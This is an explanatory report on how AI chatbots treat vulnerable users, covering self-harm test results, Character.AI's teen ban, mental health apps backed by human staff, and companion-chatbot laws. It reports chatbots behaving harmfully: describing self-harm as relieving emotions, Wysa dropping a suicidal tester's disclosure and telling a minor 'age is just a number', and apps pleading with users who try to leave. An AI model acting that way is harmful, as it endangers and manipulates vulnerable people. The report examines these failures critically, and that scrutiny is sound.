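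Short tests would have missed almost all of this. When Anthropic sent single messages about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 99.3% of the time without a prompt and 100% of the time with one.

In these tests, Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that Fable 5.1 sometimes acknowledged that self-harm can relieve difficult emotions, even while discouraging it. Before launch, the company added a rule to the model's published prompt against describing self-harm as effective, which partly corrected the problem.

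Anthropic encourages companies that build on its models to add comparable safeguards. A companion start-up that added none might begin with something like the 60% in the table, before its own persona had any effect. The website's rules might also work less well in a prompt that tells the model to play a jealous girlfriend.

The same card reports that the prompt raised Fable 5.1's score in long child-safety conversations from 84% to 100%. This is weaker evidence about vulnerable users, because some of those conversations tested whether the model would give an adult information about grooming. Anthropic has since released a newer version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these figures aren't for its latest model.

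No companion app maker appears to have published comparable before-and-after figures. The fixes aimed at personas, such as SaRFT and the guard model from *CompanionSafe*, come from researchers.

### Keeping teenagers out

Character.AI made a more drastic change. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, they could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company planned to lower in stages. It also announced an age-checking system and said it was working on ways for teenagers to make videos and stories with characters instead.

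Even a clear fall in harm after the ban wouldn't show whether the character or the model had been responsible, because the ban cut teenagers off from both at once. The ban also didn't make the characters safe for the people who could still use them, as MIRROR-Eval showed almost a year later.

Meetali Jain, whose organisation represents several families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step". But she objected that the company hadn't explained how it would verify ages while protecting privacy, or dealt with the effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent. She also pointed out that features that encourage dependence would remain, including for adults.

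Companies with general assistants have mostly let teenagers keep using them but restricted what they can do. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls that September. ChatGPT also applies stricter rules, including a ban on romantic role-play, to users it estimates are under 18. Meta announced that parents would be able to block its AI characters and see summaries of the topics their children discussed.

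ChatGPT's age prediction can misclassify a minor as an adult, which removes the extra protections, or an adult as a minor, which removes features the adult is entitled to use. OpenAI tested Astra's behaviour with the protections for minors already switched on, so the results show how Astra treats users classified as minors, but not how often age prediction correctly identifies a minor.

### Putting people behind the chatbot

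Some products reduce the danger by bringing in human staff. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) reports tests done with Stanford psychiatrists between January and April, in which researchers posed as children and teenagers on five apps. Their more than 3,100 exchanges ranged from stress at school to suicidal thoughts. These apps don't fit neatly into either category compared here, because companies sell them to help with mental health, not as partners or general assistants.

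Two of the apps, Sonar and Alongside, reach pupils through their schools. On Sonar, a human coach sends every message, while AI suggests replies and flags concerns. Alongside uses a chatbot, but when a conversation becomes risky, the app takes the pupil through a set procedure and alerts school staff. When the researchers simulated crises, a person contacted the child's guardian and the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure.

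Wysa, which anyone can download, had no such person to call. When a tester voiced suicidal thoughts, the app offered several replies to choose from, including "You misunderstood". Choosing that reply let the tester change the subject without further questions. Wysa also told a minor who sent it romantic messages that "age is just a number". Common Sense Media rated Wysa's overall risk unacceptable, Alongside's low and Sonar's minimal.

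Human staff can only act on problems they know about. Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", so a counsellor looking at the dashboard could have missed it. On Sonar, coaches could get used to approving the AI's suggestions without thinking.

Common Sense Media attributes the better ratings to how the companies use people and professional care, not to better underlying models. The 15-minute calls required people, but the school apps also differed from Wysa in other ways that could have helped. For instance, they asked for the user's age, and Alongside switched off the chat after 60 messages in three hours. The researchers didn't test either app without its staff, and Sonar's results are weak evidence of how a chatbot would behave, since pupils never talked to one.

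Catching a crisis is also different from improving someone's mental health. In the largest study of young people using one of these apps, pupils on Alongside were less distressed after a month, but across the whole group the improvement had disappeared by three months. Results for depression, anxiety and loneliness mostly showed no clear effect. The institute that produced the ratings gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers of products it evaluates, but says they have no influence over its findings.

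### What counts as a companion in law

Legislators have to decide which chatbots a rule covers before they can require any of these protections. Most definitions written in 2025 depend on what a chatbot can do or what its maker designed it for.

| Rule | What it covers | Would it cover a general assistant used as a partner? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, as enacted in 2025 | Chatbots with human-like features that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Probably |
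| New York's companion law, as enacted in 2025 | Systems designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship | Arguable |
| The GUARD Act, as introduced in the US Senate in 2025 | Chatbots designed to encourage simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Arguable |
| The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, opened in 2025 | Seven named companies whose chatbots can act as companions | Yes, if its maker is one of the seven |

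California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has the broader definition of a companion chatbot of the two state laws. ChatGPT remembers earlier conversations and can keep up a warm relationship, so it seems to qualify whatever OpenAI calls it. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help, so a product that people also use for comfort can't easily claim the exemption.

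New York's law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. It covers systems that remember users, ask emotional questions unprompted and sustain conversations about personal matters. It exempts systems that companies design and market mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT qualifies for this exemption, and that answering a user's emotional messages isn't the same as asking unprompted questions.

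The legal distinction between companions and general assistants can be awkward to apply. OpenAI has published an example of a good reply to someone who prefers AI to people. The reply encourages human connection, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT feel easier. A lawyer could use that question as evidence that ChatGPT is a companion, even though a therapist might well approve of it.

Both laws require a crisis protocol that refers suicidal users to help. Starting in July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made. A low number could mean that few users were in crisis or that the chatbot failed to detect those who were, so the count alone won't show which products are safer.

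The GUARD Act, as introduced, would have required age checks for chatbots in general but barred minors only from AI companions. An ordinary assistant might therefore still have been allowed to act as a teenager's best friend, as long as its maker hadn't designed it for that.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, avoided much of this problem by naming companies. Nolan reports that its inquiry includes OpenAI and Character.AI. It also includes Google's parent company and xAI, but not the maker of Replika. The FTC used its power to demand information for a study, so an order doesn't mean it has accused a company of breaking the law.

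A law can also target what a company claims about its product. Common Sense Media reports that California, Illinois and Nevada have taken steps to stop apps from describing their chatbots as mental health professionals. These measures could cover a companion or an assistant that poses as a therapist. But the group says that, as of May 2026, no American framework required AI mental health apps to show they were safe or effective before reaching users. It wants the FTC to study these apps, as the agency has studied companions, and the Food and Drug Administration to consider whether to regulate them as medical devices.

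### Category, function or behaviour

Regulating by category lets companies know in advance whether the rules apply to them. Companion apps also did worse than general assistants on the gravest failures in a crisis, which is some reason to regulate them first. But a company can call a companion a storytelling app, or put a character like Ani inside a general assistant. Rules limited to products sold as companions would also fail to protect the many people attached to ChatGPT.

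Regulating by function means applying the rules when people use a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist, whatever its maker intended. This is the most direct way to protect someone who has fallen in love with ChatGPT. But a company has to monitor private conversations to learn how people use its product, and will often misjudge it.

OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% implies that 1,500 in every million users are heavily attached. Suppose a detector identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, both invented rates. It would find 1,350 attached users and also flag 9,985 who weren't, so almost nine in ten flags would be mistaken. That may be tolerable if a flag leads only to a reminder to take a break, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts or contacting families.

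A rule based on measured behaviour would set limits on failures in a standard test and apply them to every chatbot. It would have caught Grok's default mode, which a rule limited to companion products would miss. Companies could choose their own fix, such as retraining the model or changing the prompt. Regulators would have to test the finished product. A test of Fable 5.1 alone would have underestimated the safety of Claude's website, and a test of the website would have overestimated the safety of a start-up's product that used the model without the website's prompt.

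The limits would have to allow for some failures. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. He argued that it could amount to a ban on minors using such tools. The MIRROR-Eval results support his worry about the bill's wording, since even the best assistants tested sometimes behaved harmfully.

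Behavioural tests work better for crisis handling than for harmful attachment, because attachment can take months to develop. For attachment, a law could ban or restrict specific practices, such as pleading with users who try to leave, on any product. De Freitas and colleagues needed only a few messages to find out which apps did that.
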